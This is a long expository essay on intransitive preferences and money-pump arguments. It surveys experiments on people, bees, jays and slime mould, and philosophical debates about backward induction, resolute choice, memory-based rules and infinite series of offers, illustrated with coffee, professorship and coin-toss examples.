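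If a person draws a transitive ranking at random for each question, their three answers will form a cycle in a given direction at most 8/27 of the time (about 30%), because the triangle inequality limits the three choice probabilities to a total of 2. *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2011) derives the same limit for someone who compares options by sampling each one once. The seventeen students with cyclic choices in May's study were 27% of his group, and the most lopsided set in Loomes's experiment produced the predicted cycle 28% of the time. Both figures are just under the limit, so neither result requires cyclic preferences. However, for most sets in Loomes's experiment, all three questions were on one sheet and participants could go back and change their answers. For random rankings to explain those cycles, participants would have had to change their rankings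 within minutes without noticing the conflict.

Forcing people to choose makes accidental cycles more likely. Neither Tversky nor Regenwetter and colleagues let participants say that they were indifferent or had no preference. Someone with a preferential gap must still pick an option, and may pick each about half the time. If chance tips each pair slightly toward one option, the majority choices can form a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people express indifference.

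### Newer tests on people

To tell real cycles from mistakes, Michael Birnbaum asks people the same set of questions twice and checks whether the whole pattern of answers repeats. Suppose someone ranks A above B above C but answers each question wrongly 10% of the time. The probability that they get only the question about A and C wrong, which produces a cycle, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. The probability that the same cycle appears both times is under 1%. For someone with a real cycle and the same error rate, it is about 53%.

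*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) notes that Tversky's analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. In Birnbaum's experiments with similar gambles, few people repeated the cycle. *Risky decision making* also argues that transitive preferences, combined with changes of mind and errors, could explain the evidence from both Tversky and Loomes.

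Circles may be more common when the options themselves invite them. Four dice described by Poddiakov, in *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?*, show how:

| Die | Faces | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | B, two times in three |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | C, two times in three |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | D, two times in three |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | A, two times in three |

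Poddiakov argues that circular choice is correct here, and that psychologists treat circles as errors because they mostly test options that have a natural order. Circular choice is correct in a game where the higher roll wins. But in that game, choosing A over B means playing A against B, which is a different outcome from playing A against D. The player only prefers winning, and that preference isn't cyclic. If each die instead paid the number it rolled in dollars, whatever the other die showed, someone who still chose the die of each pair that was more likely to pay more would have cyclic preferences, and a trader could charge them for swaps.

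Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries along these lines and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice. They concluded that noise could not explain the result. Birnbaum replied that changing preferences and response errors could together explain it.

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to test whether noise explains the circles. People choose more slowly and less consistently between options they value almost equally, so if noise caused the circles, each one would tend to include at least one slow choice. In one existing data set, the average participant's majority choices formed about 20 of 95 possible circles, and 54% of those circles contained only fast choices. In a second data set, they formed 47 of 306, and 90% of those contained only fast choices.

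This simple count can't rule out changing rankings, because the professor might answer quickly every day. The full method also compares the response times for the two answers. The professor chooses B over A only on Wednesdays, when B is the nearest place and A the furthest. If larger differences lead to faster answers, these minority choices should be her quickest, which would be a reason not to treat her majority choices as fixed preferences. An earlier version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), found genuine cycles in 19% of the sets of options in one data set and 14% in the other, counting only sets for which the method could establish every preference.

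These are the strongest results in favour of cyclic preferences, provided that response times track the strength of preference in choices between gambles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite several studies showing that they do. In a typical cycle, people repeatedly gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up much of that chance for a much bigger prize. Tversky's students cycled in the opposite direction, so a single rule for ignoring small differences probably can't account for both patterns. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues, 2024) compares explanations in which people weigh all the features with explanations in which they ignore some.

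Moral choices have so far looked more orderly. Regenwetter and others gave people short descriptions of wrongs, such as physical harm and disloyalty, and asked which of two was worse. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports that the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with a single transitive ranking plus noise. The noise was considerable, since a model that allowed only low error rates did poorly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), who applied the same tests to AI in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, report that most of these participants ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad.

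The anthropologist Scott Atran reported cyclic preferences among Islamist militants in Indonesia. According to Philosophy Talk, they generally preferred an ordinary attack to an equally effective suicide attack, a pilgrimage to Mecca to an ordinary attack, and a suicide attack to the pilgrimage. Atran concluded that sacred values are not transitive. The Philosophy Talk post compares the militants to someone who takes three slices of cake over two, and two over one, but one over three to avoid looking greedy. Taking one slice when three are on offer is a different outcome from taking one when two are on offer. Similarly, perhaps the militants thought that choosing a pilgrimage over martyrdom would look cowardly. But such an explanation needs its own evidence, such as the militants' own answers, because any cycle can be explained away by inventing a hidden difference between the outcomes.

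### Bees, jays and slime mould

Animals can't report their preferences, but experimenters can offer them the same choice hundreds of times. In 1994, Sharoni Shafir reported that honeybees had intransitive preferences among artificial flowers that differed in the amount of nectar and the depth of the tube holding it. In 2001, Thomas Waite gave grey jays choices between tubes holding one, two or three raisins, with larger numbers placed further in. The birds tended to take one raisin over two and two over three, but not one over three.

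Regenwetter and colleagues criticise both studies for concentrating on one predicted cycle and testing each pair separately, which increases the risk of a false positive. But when they reanalysed Waite's data with the triangle inequality, four of the 12 birds still violated it significantly, a much higher rate than they found in people. With a 5% false-positive rate per bird, four or more would do so by chance in only about one in 450 experiments.

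Hunger could explain such a result without any cycle. Suppose a well-fed jay avoids going deep into a tube and ranks one raisin above two and two above three, while a hungry jay has the opposite ranking. The experimenter happens to test the pairs at different times:

| Pair offered | State of the bird | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| One raisin or two | Well fed | One |
| Two raisins or three | Well fed | Two |
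| One raisin or three | Hungry | Three |

If the bird makes these choices 90% of the time, the left side of the triangle inequality is 1.7, the same as for a true cycle. The inequality is a valid test only if the mixture of rankings is the same for every pair, and here the bird's ranking depends on which pair it faces.

Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik showed in 2004 that differences in hunger can look like changes in preference. Animals have to learn about their options by trying them, and different options can leave them with different amounts of food. In experiments with starlings, adding a poor third option seemed to change the birds' preference between the other two, but only when their energy levels differed between tests. These experiments didn't test for cyclic preferences, but the same problem arises whenever an experimenter tests each pair of options in a separate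 session. Mixing the pairs within each session would largely avoid it.

Other species chose transitively. In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered a slime mould, a brainless single-celled organism, foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which it avoids. Its preferences formed a consistent ranking. But adding a poor third food made it more likely to choose one of the other two, so the value of a food seemed to depend on what else was available. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) also cites a 2017 study by Devin Arbuthnott and others in which fruit flies chose mates transitively. According to a press release in Lab Manager about a later review, most claims that animals are rational or irrational lacked adequate support.

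### When natural selection favours a circle

Biologists have found reasons why an animal might do best with cyclic preferences. In 2007, Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer modelled an animal whose options remain available in the future, so a food source it doesn't choose today can still protect it against a run of bad luck. The animal can therefore take a risk when the alternative is a reliable source, but not when the alternative is also risky. The best choice from each pair depends on how both options affect the animal's future, so the best choices need not be transitive.

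McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston described a related effect in 2014, in which the food an animal sees is a clue to what it will find next. Invented numbers show how this can work:

| Food | Energy | Time to eat |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 units | 1 minute |
| B | 6 units | 2 minutes |
| C | 8 units | 3 minutes |

Each step down the table brings two more units of energy for one more minute of eating. The extra minute is worth it in a poor area, where the animal could gain only one unit a minute by looking for other food, but not in a rich area, where it could gain three. Suppose B grows only in rich areas. An animal that sees B then knows it is in a rich area, so it eats A when it sees A and B, and B when it sees B and C. When it sees only A and C, it is probably in a poor area, so it eats C. These choices form a cycle, yet each one gets the animal as much food as it can expect.

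The animal does not have cyclic preferences over complete outcomes, since it always prefers more food. It would also be hard to exploit. A trader could lead it through the cycle only by introducing and removing B, relying on the animal's belief that B is a sign of plentiful food. The trader would then profit from knowing something the animal didn't, which doesn't count as exploitation. An observer who saw only the animal's choices could easily conclude that its preferences were cyclic.

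### Has anyone been pumped?

The clearest attempts to money-pump real people used preference reversals. Many people prefer a bet with a good chance of a modest prize to one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. Suppose someone prices the safer bet at $5 and the riskier one at $7. A trader can sell them the riskier bet for $7, exchange it for the safer bet they prefer, and buy that back for $5. The person ends up with neither bet and has lost $2.

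In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu put people through this kind of trade for real money, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. In an earlier experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien, the threat of such trades made the gaps between people's prices and choices smaller but did not make reversals less frequent. Like the dean's professor, someone in such an experiment could be excused for the first loss because the trades were a surprise, but not for going through the same trades again.

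Tversky gave an example of how people might do something similar to themselves. A man intends to buy the basic model of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering because the extra cost seems small beside the price of the car, then adds a radio and power brakes for the same reason, and ends up with a car costing $2,593. He then realises that he would rather have the basic model than pay $504 for all the extras. He has not been exploited, because he has the extras he paid for. He would be exploited only if he went back to the basic model without getting a full refund.

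Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum estimated in 2011 how much money a trader could extract from ordinary shoppers. Their money pump index looks for inconsistent purchases, as in this invented example:

| | Price of bread | Price of cheese | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 bread, 2 cheese | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 bread, 4 cheese | $10 | $8 |

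Each week, the household pays $10 for one basket when it could have had the other for $8. If prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket when it cost $8 and sell it to the household for $10 the next week. The trader would make $4 for every $20 the household spent, so the index is 4/20, or 20%.

Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 American households. Most households made inconsistent purchases at some point, but the average index was only about 6%, and no one actually took money from them. Even 6% may overstate how inconsistent their preferences were, because a family that had guests one week and a full freezer the next could produce the same figures without having a preference cycle.

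Tversky doubted that choosing in a circle is necessarily irrational. A shortcut such as ignoring small differences saves effort and usually leads to a good choice, so it may be worth using unless someone designs the options to exploit it. Supermarkets in the study did not set prices separately for each household. The 6% estimate therefore shows roughly how much a trader could have taken from a household based on its past purchases, but not how much the household would lose to a trader who knew its habits and could choose what to offer next.

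## Can a money pump work on an agent that looks ahead?

The dean's professor loses money because he treats each swap as if it were the only one. An agent that knew all the offers in advance could use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and using those predictions to choose now. In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick wrote that someone who sees what is coming "need not act as if he wore blinders", and by the 1990s many decision theorists thought that foresight made cyclic preferences safe. Rabinowicz had argued the same, but his *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) describes a series of offers that makes an agent with cyclic preferences lose money even if it uses backward induction.

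The coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar (A) to two (B), two to three (C), and three to one. Let A− mean that she has cup A and ten cents less. She still prefers A− to B, and C to A−.

### How foresight stops the standard pump

In the standard pump, the drinker starts with A. A seller offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B plus ten cents, and the trading ends as soon as she refuses. To use backward induction, she starts with the last offer and works back:

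| Offer | Result if she accepts | Result if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for B, plus ten cents | A− | B | Accept |
| B for C | A−, because she would then accept the last offer | C | Refuse |
| C for A | C, because she would then refuse B | A | Accept |

She takes C and then stops. She has paid nothing, and she prefers the cup she now holds to the one she started with.

Rabinowicz gives a general reason why no pump of this kind can hurt her, however long it is. She knows where the first swap would lead, so she would make it only if she preferred that result to the cup in her hand.

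Knowing the offers doesn't protect the drinker unless she also predicts her own choices. Suppose she compares all the possible results, decides to aim for B, and makes the first two swaps to get it. Once she holds B, the seller offers her A for ten cents, and she pays because she prefers A− to B. Gustafsson calls this naive choice, because she chose a plan without considering whether she would follow it.

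### A seller who repeats the offers

Foresight works against the standard pump because a refusal ends the trading. Rabinowicz therefore made the seller persistent. There are three rounds, and whenever the drinker refuses an offer, the seller repeats it in the next round. While she holds A he offers C, while she holds C he offers B, and while she holds B he offers A for ten cents. (Rabinowicz's own version charges a fee for every swap, but one fee is enough.) Her final cup depends only on how many swaps she makes:

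| Swaps made | Final result |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| One | C |
| Two | B |
| Three | A− |

She prefers each result in the table to the one above it, so in the last round she accepts whatever the seller offers. In the middle round, she knows that she will accept in the last one. Refusing now would leave her with one fewer swap at the end, which she likes less, so she accepts. At the start, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B. She prefers A−, so she accepts. She makes all three swaps and pays ten cents for the cup she started with. Rabinowicz proved that the same thing happens with cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the fees never outweigh her preferences.

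A well-known objection to backward induction applies here. To decide whether to refuse the seller's first offer, the drinker has to predict what she would do after refusing it. But backward induction implies that refusing would be a mistake, so she has to assume that she would choose well right after making a mistake, which she might reasonably doubt.

Doubts about her own judgement could even save her money. Suppose she expects that if she accepted C in the first round, she would irrationally refuse both remaining offers and end up with C. She also expects that if she refused C, she would accept the next two offers and end up with B. Since she prefers B to C, she should refuse C, and she gets B for free. Gustafsson points out that these expectations are consistent, because she expects to choose irrationally only after accepting the first offer, which would itself be irrational given what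 she expects. To rule out such expectations, we would have to require rational agents to trust their own judgement even after they have chosen irrationally.

Rabinowicz thought that in a fairly short series, an agent that began with firm confidence in itself could dismiss an error as an isolated mistake. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that some agents begin with less confidence, and that two errors in a row would be hard to put down to coincidence. Dougherty also says Rabinowicz was wrong to write that the final choice is the only one the agent must have made a mistake to reach. But Rabinowicz was writing about the standard pump, where this is correct, because the drinker reaches the offer of A− only by wrongly giving up C. It would be false of the pump with repeated offers, so the objection to that pump stands.

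Dougherty's own pump doesn't depend on such predictions. In a coffee version, the drinker starts with one cup of each kind, and the seller offers her three swaps: her A for a C, her C for a B, and her B for an A if she also pays ten cents. She prefers to make each swap whatever she does about the others. After all three, she again has one cup of each kind, but ten cents less.

This version works only if her preference between two cups doesn't depend on what else she has. Dougherty admits that someone could have cyclic preferences over single pints of ice cream and transitive ones when holding two or more. The coffee drinker could easily be like that, since she wants to cut down on sugar and now has three cups in front of her. This version also works only if her choices don't influence each other. If making one swap would cause her to make them all, and refusing it would cause her to refuse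 them all, she should compare the result of making every swap with the result of making none, and refuse.

### Paying to be left alone

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) deals with the problem of trust by reversing the order of the offers. In its Upfront Money Pump, the drinker again starts with A. The seller first offers to end the trading for ten cents, which would leave her with A−. If she refuses, he offers her B for A. If she refuses that too, he offers her C for A. The trading ends as soon as she accepts an offer. If she refuses all three, she keeps A and all her money.

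At the last offer, the drinker would be choosing between C and A, and she would take C. So when the seller offers B, she knows that refusing it would lead to C, and she would take B because she prefers it to C. When he asks for ten cents at the beginning, she knows that refusing would lead to B, and she pays because she prefers A− to B. She has paid to keep a cup of coffee that she could have kept for free by saying no three times. The seller never has to hand over B or C, but she has to believe that he would.

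At every stage of this series, backward induction tells the drinker to accept, and accepting ends the trading. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such a problem BI-terminating. They need to assume only that she remains rational, and trusts herself to remain so, for as long as she has made no mistake. Their proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose it is rational to refuse A−. Then she has made no mistake when the seller offers B, and she still trusts herself.
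2. Suppose it is also rational to refuse B. Then she would reach the offer of C without a mistake, and she would take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B was not rational after all, and she would take B.
3. Refusing A− therefore leads to B. She prefers A− to B, so refusing A− was not rational either, which contradicts the first supposition.

The same proof doesn't work for the pump with repeated offers. By backward induction, the drinker should accept C in the first round, and she has more choices to make afterwards. If we suppose refusing C is rational, accepting it may be a mistake, and the weaker assumption doesn't cover what she would do after a mistake.

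Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe an earlier puzzle by Rabinowicz that came close to this design. In coffee terms, the seller offers B for A, then C for B, then A plus a ten-cent bonus for C, and any refusal ends the trading. If the drinker prefers C even to A with the bonus, she would refuse the last offer. She would therefore keep B rather than trade it for C, so she keeps A rather than trade it for B. She misses the bonus but loses nothing she had, so this isn't exploitation. The upfront pump uses a fee at the beginning instead of a bonus at the end.

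The seller can also lengthen the pump for larger cycles. He asks for his fee first and then offers each of the other options in the order of the cycle.

### Raising the price

Ten cents is not much to lose, and some critics have complained that money pumps need only cause negligible losses. Gustafsson thinks the size of the loss is irrelevant, because paying anything for what one could have kept is a sign of irrationality. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also show how to make the loss as large as the seller likes. Suppose the drinker would always pay ten cents more for the cup she prefers, however much both cups had already cost her. The seller can then make a longer series of offers:

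| Offer, in order | Result of refusing |
|---|---|
| A less 60 cents | B less 50 cents |
| B less 50 cents | C less 40 cents |
| C less 40 cents | A less 30 cents |
| A less 30 cents | B less 20 cents |
| B less 20 cents | C less 10 cents |
| C less 10 cents | A for free |

In every row, she prefers the offer to the result of refusing it, so she accepts at once and pays 60 cents for her own cup. If the seller adds three more offers at the top, she pays 90 cents.

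Gustafsson and Rabinowicz raise the price in one-cent steps to $1,000,000.02. This takes 100,000,002 possible offers, but the seller has to make only one, because the agent accepts it. The series is still BI-terminating, so the proof requires no stronger assumption about trust than before.

No real coffee drinker would lose a million dollars this way, because she would have to keep preferring C to A by more than the price of the next step even when paying it would leave her nearly broke. The loss is unlimited only if the agent's preferences stay the same despite the extra charge at every level of wealth. Otherwise, the seller can raise the price only until one of the preferences in the cycle changes.

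### What the argument assumes

The upfront pump depends on several assumptions, which do different jobs:

| Assumption | What it does in the coffee example |
|---|---|
| Any strict preference is worth some small price | Ensures that some fee is small enough for the drinker to prefer A− to B |
| Her preferences stay fixed | Lets her predict her later choices from what she prefers now |
| Only what she can still reach matters to a choice | Means that, when the seller offers C, she simply compares C with A and ignores what she has already refused |
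| She knows the whole set of offers | Lets her reason backwards, and rules out ignorance as the cause of her loss |
| She stays rational, and trusts herself to, unless she makes a mistake | Lets her act on her predictions |
| The series of offers is possible | Ensures that she could actually face these choices |

Most attempts to defend cyclic preferences deny one of these assumptions, usually by letting the agent's past plans or refusals affect its current choice. Gustafsson argues that if an agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to avoid paying, the argument against those preferences has succeeded.

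The last assumption is not obviously true. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go climbing. Staying at home when he could go climbing may be a different outcome from staying at home when he couldn't. If so, his preferences are not cyclic, and a trader who adds mountaineering to the offers changes the outcome of staying at home. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. By that test, the two ways of staying at home can be different outcomes, since a rational person might care about cowardice, but a cup with one lump of sugar is the same drink whatever else the seller offers.

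Even with all these assumptions, the drinker's decision to pay looks sensible. If she refuses, she will end up with B, and she prefers A−. She can't count on keeping A, because she can't make her later self refuse C. Gustafsson accepts that her choice is sensible and blames her cyclic preferences instead, since they are the reason she can't rely on herself to keep A.

Rabinowicz doubted that exploitability proves irrationality, and compared a person making choices over time to a couple who share their property. His example uses the three-step pump, but the upfront pump also works on the couple. Suppose they own A. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. She decides whether to accept A− and C, and he decides whether to accept B. She would take C at the end, so he would take B before that. To avoid ending up with B, she pays ten cents at the start to keep A. The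 couple have paid to keep something they already owned, although neither has cyclic preferences and both foresaw the later choices.

The couple lose money because they disagree. Gustafsson replies that a single agent with fixed preferences doesn't have this excuse. The drinker who pays the seller already prefers C to A, so she agrees with the choice she would make later, and her loss comes from the cycle alone. Rabinowicz could still say that her preferences are rational if she has good grounds for them, as someone comparing options in several respects might. But that would only give her a reason to accept the loss, without preventing it.

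### Infinite series of offers

Another objection is that money pumps prove too much, because a seller who can make infinitely many offers can apparently exploit even agents with ordinary preferences. Suppose a different customer has A and prefers more money to less. The seller offers her ten cents, then another ten cents, and so on without end. She can stop at any point and keep what she has received, but if she never stops, she must give it all back and pay ten cents. At each point, taking one more payment and then stopping is better for her than stopping immediately. If she always follows this reasoning, she never stops and ends up with A−.

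Barrett and Arntzenius, in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, describe a similar case in which an agent that takes the largest profit on each of infinitely many transactions does worse than one that takes the smallest. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give a version with banknotes. A bank offers a man ten numbered roubles if he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has. It makes this offer at 12:00, 12:30, 12:45 and so on, so infinitely many offers fit into an hour. Each exchange leaves him nine roubles richer, but by one o'clock he has burned every rouble he received.

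Gustafsson answers the objection with backward induction. Suppose the customer were rationally required to accept every offer. At the first offer, she would predict that she would accept the rest and end up with A−. She could keep A by refusing, so she ought to refuse, which contradicts the supposition. She therefore can't be rationally required to accept every offer. Gustafsson adds that she can't even be rationally permitted to, if she avoids any choice that might rationally lead to something worse than every result of the alternative.

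This reply doesn't tell the customer when to stop. She can't simply stop at the first opportunity, because the seller could begin by offering to leave her alone for ten cents and charge twenty cents if she never stops. Gustafsson tentatively suggests that she should walk away with A, since any later stopping point would be arbitrary and she would see no reason to respect it once she got there. Whatever she does, she gives up money she could have had. Gustafsson's test excludes missed gains because counting them as exploitation would make even people who just prefer more money exploitable.

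Another example from Arntzenius and colleagues is harder for Gustafsson to answer. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and offers an infinite list of bets on when that will happen:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $1.50 |
| 2 | $9 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $4 if on toss 1 | 25 cents |
| 3 | $21 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $10 if on toss 2 | 12.5 cents |
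| 4 | $45 if tails first comes on toss 4 | $22 if on toss 3 | 6.25 cents |

Every bet is favourable on average, but anyone who takes them all is certain to lose a dollar. For example, if the first tails comes on toss 2, Bet 2 wins $9, Bet 3 loses $10, and the other bets are void. The overall loss is the same whichever toss gives the first tails, because each win is a dollar smaller than the loss on the next bet. If tails never comes, Bet 1 loses a dollar.

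Gustafsson's reply doesn't apply here, because refusing one bet doesn't cancel the rest. Suppose an agent predicts that it will take every other bet. If it refuses Bet 1, it loses $4 half the time and $1 otherwise, an average of $2.50. If it takes Bet 1, it loses only $1. An agent that values every dollar equally and can't commit itself in advance therefore takes all the bets and loses a dollar for certain, even though it maximizes expected utility (the probability-weighted average of its utilities) and knows all the bets in advance.

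Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that a sure loss from infinitely many bets doesn't count against an agent's preferences or beliefs, and that an agent can prevent the loss if it can bind itself in advance. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects the argument that disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if it happens only to agents that can't bind themselves. That argument would also excuse the coffee drinker, who could keep A for free if she could bind herself to refuse every offer.

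A better response is to restrict the argument to finite series. Gustafsson can't justify this restriction by saying that nobody will ever face infinitely many offers, because he holds that a situation only has to be possible to count against an agent's preferences. But the restriction makes sense for anyone who wants to know what an agent could actually lose. The coin bets also require both the prizes and the agent's utility to grow without limit. An agent whose utility had an upper limit would eventually refuse to bet, because doubling an enormous prize would add almost nothing to its value. In a finite series, an expected-utility maximizer that uses backward induction never does worse by its own standards than if it had walked away, whereas three possible offers are enough to make the coffee drinker pay.

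## Can a cyclic agent avoid loss by planning, memory or refusal?

An agent with cyclic preferences can avoid paying in the upfront pump, but nearly every way of doing so requires acting against one of those preferences. In the coffee version, the seller offers to let the drinker keep her own cup, A, for ten cents (A−), then offers B, then C. She accepts A− because she expects that she would otherwise take B. To keep A for free, she has to refuse all three offers, even though she would rather have C than A when the last offer comes.

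### Keeping to a plan

In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen argued that agents should be resolute. A resolute agent considers every result it could reach, picks a plan that leads to one it finds acceptable, and then carries out the plan step by step. A resolute drinker could plan to refuse all three offers, and she would keep both her cup and her ten cents. She could also plan to get B or C. But any plan that saves her the ten cents goes against her preferences at one of the offers:

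| Plan | Where it goes against her preferences |
|---|---|
| Refuse everything and keep A | At the last offer, she prefers C to A |
| Refuse twice, then take C | At the second offer, she prefers B to C |
| Refuse once, then take B | At the first offer, she prefers A− to B |
| Pay at once and keep A− | Nowhere |

As Rabinowicz (2014) reads him in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, McClennen thought that people should keep to a plan when it is a reasonable compromise between their earlier and later selves that benefits all of them. He did not think that a decision binds someone merely because she once made it. By this standard, the drinker gains even when she turns down C. If she couldn't keep to plans, she would have paid at the start and would now have A−, so keeping A leaves her ten cents better off.

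Gustafsson replies that this may be a good reason to make the plan, but it isn't a reason to follow it. Once the seller offers C, the drinker is choosing between A and C, no longer between A and A−, and she prefers C even after taking into account everything she cares about. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational for her to keep A.

Rabinowicz also denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks the rationality of a choice depends on what the agent believes and values at the time. He regards resoluteness as a useful form of self-control, which people have in varying degrees and tend to have more of over short periods. A drinker who can resist a sweeter coffee for ten minutes will keep A if the seller makes all his offers in that time. Rabinowicz suggests that agents should consider only plans they expect to carry out. If the drinker knows she would give in and take C, she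 can't count on keeping A, so paying ten cents is again the sensible choice.

A plan might instead protect her by changing what she wants or what she can do. Suppose that once she decides to keep A, she stops preferring C. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the argument, because she escapes only by giving up the cycle. Or suppose that the decision makes her unable to accept C. He replies that people can still break their plans. A decision that did bind her would also be an extra option, which the original series of offers doesn't include, and if we add it, we can also suppose that it takes effort. If she would pay 20 cents to avoid that effort, she would rather pay the seller ten.

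Rabinowicz had earlier rejected the objection that planning changes the problem. A resolute agent "is not a robot", he wrote, and makes a new decision at each offer. This reply works for a drinker who keeps A through self-control, but not for one whose decision removes her later choices.

Whether the agent loses money depends less on whether resolute choice is rational than on whether the agent can manage it. An agent that reliably carries out its plans keeps the ten cents, even if Gustafsson is right that its last choice is irrational. A weaker policy of following a plan only until one prefers to leave it would not prevent the drinker's loss, though it can help an agent with preferential gaps.

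### Remembering earlier refusals

Frederic Schick, who thought that a person could stop a money pump by foreseeing the trades ahead, also pointed out that the value of several deals together need not equal the sum of their separate values. Rabinowicz gives the example of cutlery: someone who can have only one piece may do best with a knife, but someone who already has a knife gains more from a fork than from a second knife. Similarly, an agent that remembers its earlier trades can judge the next one in combination with them, and refuse a swap it would accept in isolation.

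A simple rule of this kind is never to choose anything you like less than something you have already turned down or given up. In the upfront pump, the drinker who refuses A− can't then take B, because she prefers A− to B. After refusing B, she can't take C, because she prefers B to C. She therefore knows she will keep A if she refuses to pay, so she refuses.

The rule also works without foresight. The professor would pay the dean $20 to exchange his full professorship for the assistant professorship. He would then refuse the associate professorship, because he prefers the full professorship he gave up.

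But when preferences are cyclic, this rule can forbid every option. Suppose the seller offers the drinker B again after she has refused C. She can't take B, because she turned down A−, and she can't keep A, because she turned down C. She needs another rule for these cases, such as keeping whatever she has. An agent with preferential gaps but no cycles can follow the original rule without acting against any of its preferences.

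An agent that uses its memory this way violates the upfront pump's assumption that a choice depends only on the options the agent can still reach. The drinker would swap A for C if that were the seller's only offer, but in the pump she refuses the same swap because of offers that are no longer open to her.

Whether she still has cyclic preferences depends on why she refuses. Suppose the waiter brings her C by mistake. If she refused only to follow a rule, she will be pleased, because she still prefers C to A. If she refused because she dislikes having C after turning down B, she will be disappointed. In that case her preferences are about whole sequences of events and need not form a cycle.

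In the online discussion *a confusion about preference orderings*, one participant objects to treating all preferences as preferences over complete histories, because money-pump arguments would then make no sense. An agent that ranks histories might most prefer the one in which it pays for three swaps and ends up where it started. Someone who enjoys haggling could have this preference, and they would have lost nothing by their own standards. But an observer could excuse any loss by claiming afterwards that the agent preferred that history, so such a claim needs evidence besides the loss itself.

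### Counting the loss as a different outcome

The drinker could also treat "A− when I could have kept A" as a different outcome from A−. She might prefer A− to B if she could not have kept A for free, but prefer B to A− if she could have. In the upfront pump, she would then refuse to pay. But she would still take C at the last offer, so she would take B before that. She saves ten cents but ends up with a worse cup, because B tastes the same to her as A and contains more sugar.

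To keep A, she would also have to dislike taking C when she could have kept A. But she can always keep A when choosing between A and C, so this would mean giving up her preference for C over A.

If agents could redescribe outcomes without limit, no pattern of choices would break any rule of rationality. Suppose someone chooses an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear, and a pear over an apple. If an apple offered with an orange counts as a different outcome from an apple offered with a pear, and likewise for the other fruit, the three choices involve six different outcomes and can't form a cycle.

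This is why Gustafsson distinguishes two outcomes only if a rational person might care about the difference. He argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about a missed chance to keep A for free. Suppose the drinker in the standard pump has already swapped A for C and C for B, and the seller now offers her A for ten cents. She can no longer get A for free, so the missed chance is a sunk cost. If she let it affect her choice, she would be like someone who finishes a bad meal because they have paid for it.

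The upfront pump is harder for Gustafsson, because the seller asks for money while the drinker can still keep A for free by refusing every offer. He replies that she knows she won't keep A, so she should treat losing it as a cost that will be sunk. This reply is weaker than one about a past payment, which nobody can undo. The drinker would lose A only through her own later choices, so a resolute drinker could keep A and would have no reason to treat it as lost.

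Gustafsson acknowledges that his restriction departs from a purely formal theory of rationality, which would let people care about anything. Someone who prefers a formal theory can accept the drinker's special dislike of paying for what she could have kept, but then needs another way to stop every rule of rationality from becoming empty.

### Refusing to pay

If the drinker never paid for anything, she would again save her ten cents in the upfront pump and end up with B. How bad this is depends on the cycle. A professor who refused to pay in the same pump would end up as an associate professor instead of a full professor. He prefers the full professorship, but the associate post pays $500 more, so it isn't dominated, and the dean hasn't exploited him.

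A policy of never paying also doesn't help when nobody asks for money. In the ten-cent bonus puzzle from Rabinowicz's *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001), the drinker loses out by refusing the first swap.

An agent's preferences might instead be so weak that it won't pay any price, however small, to act on them. A trader can try to get round this by asking for a small chance of a payment. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* objects that arbitrarily small chances don't exist in practice, because something physical has to produce them. Forty coin tosses can produce a chance of about one in a trillion, but no one could ever make enough tosses to produce a chance of one in Graham's number, an integer far too large to write out.

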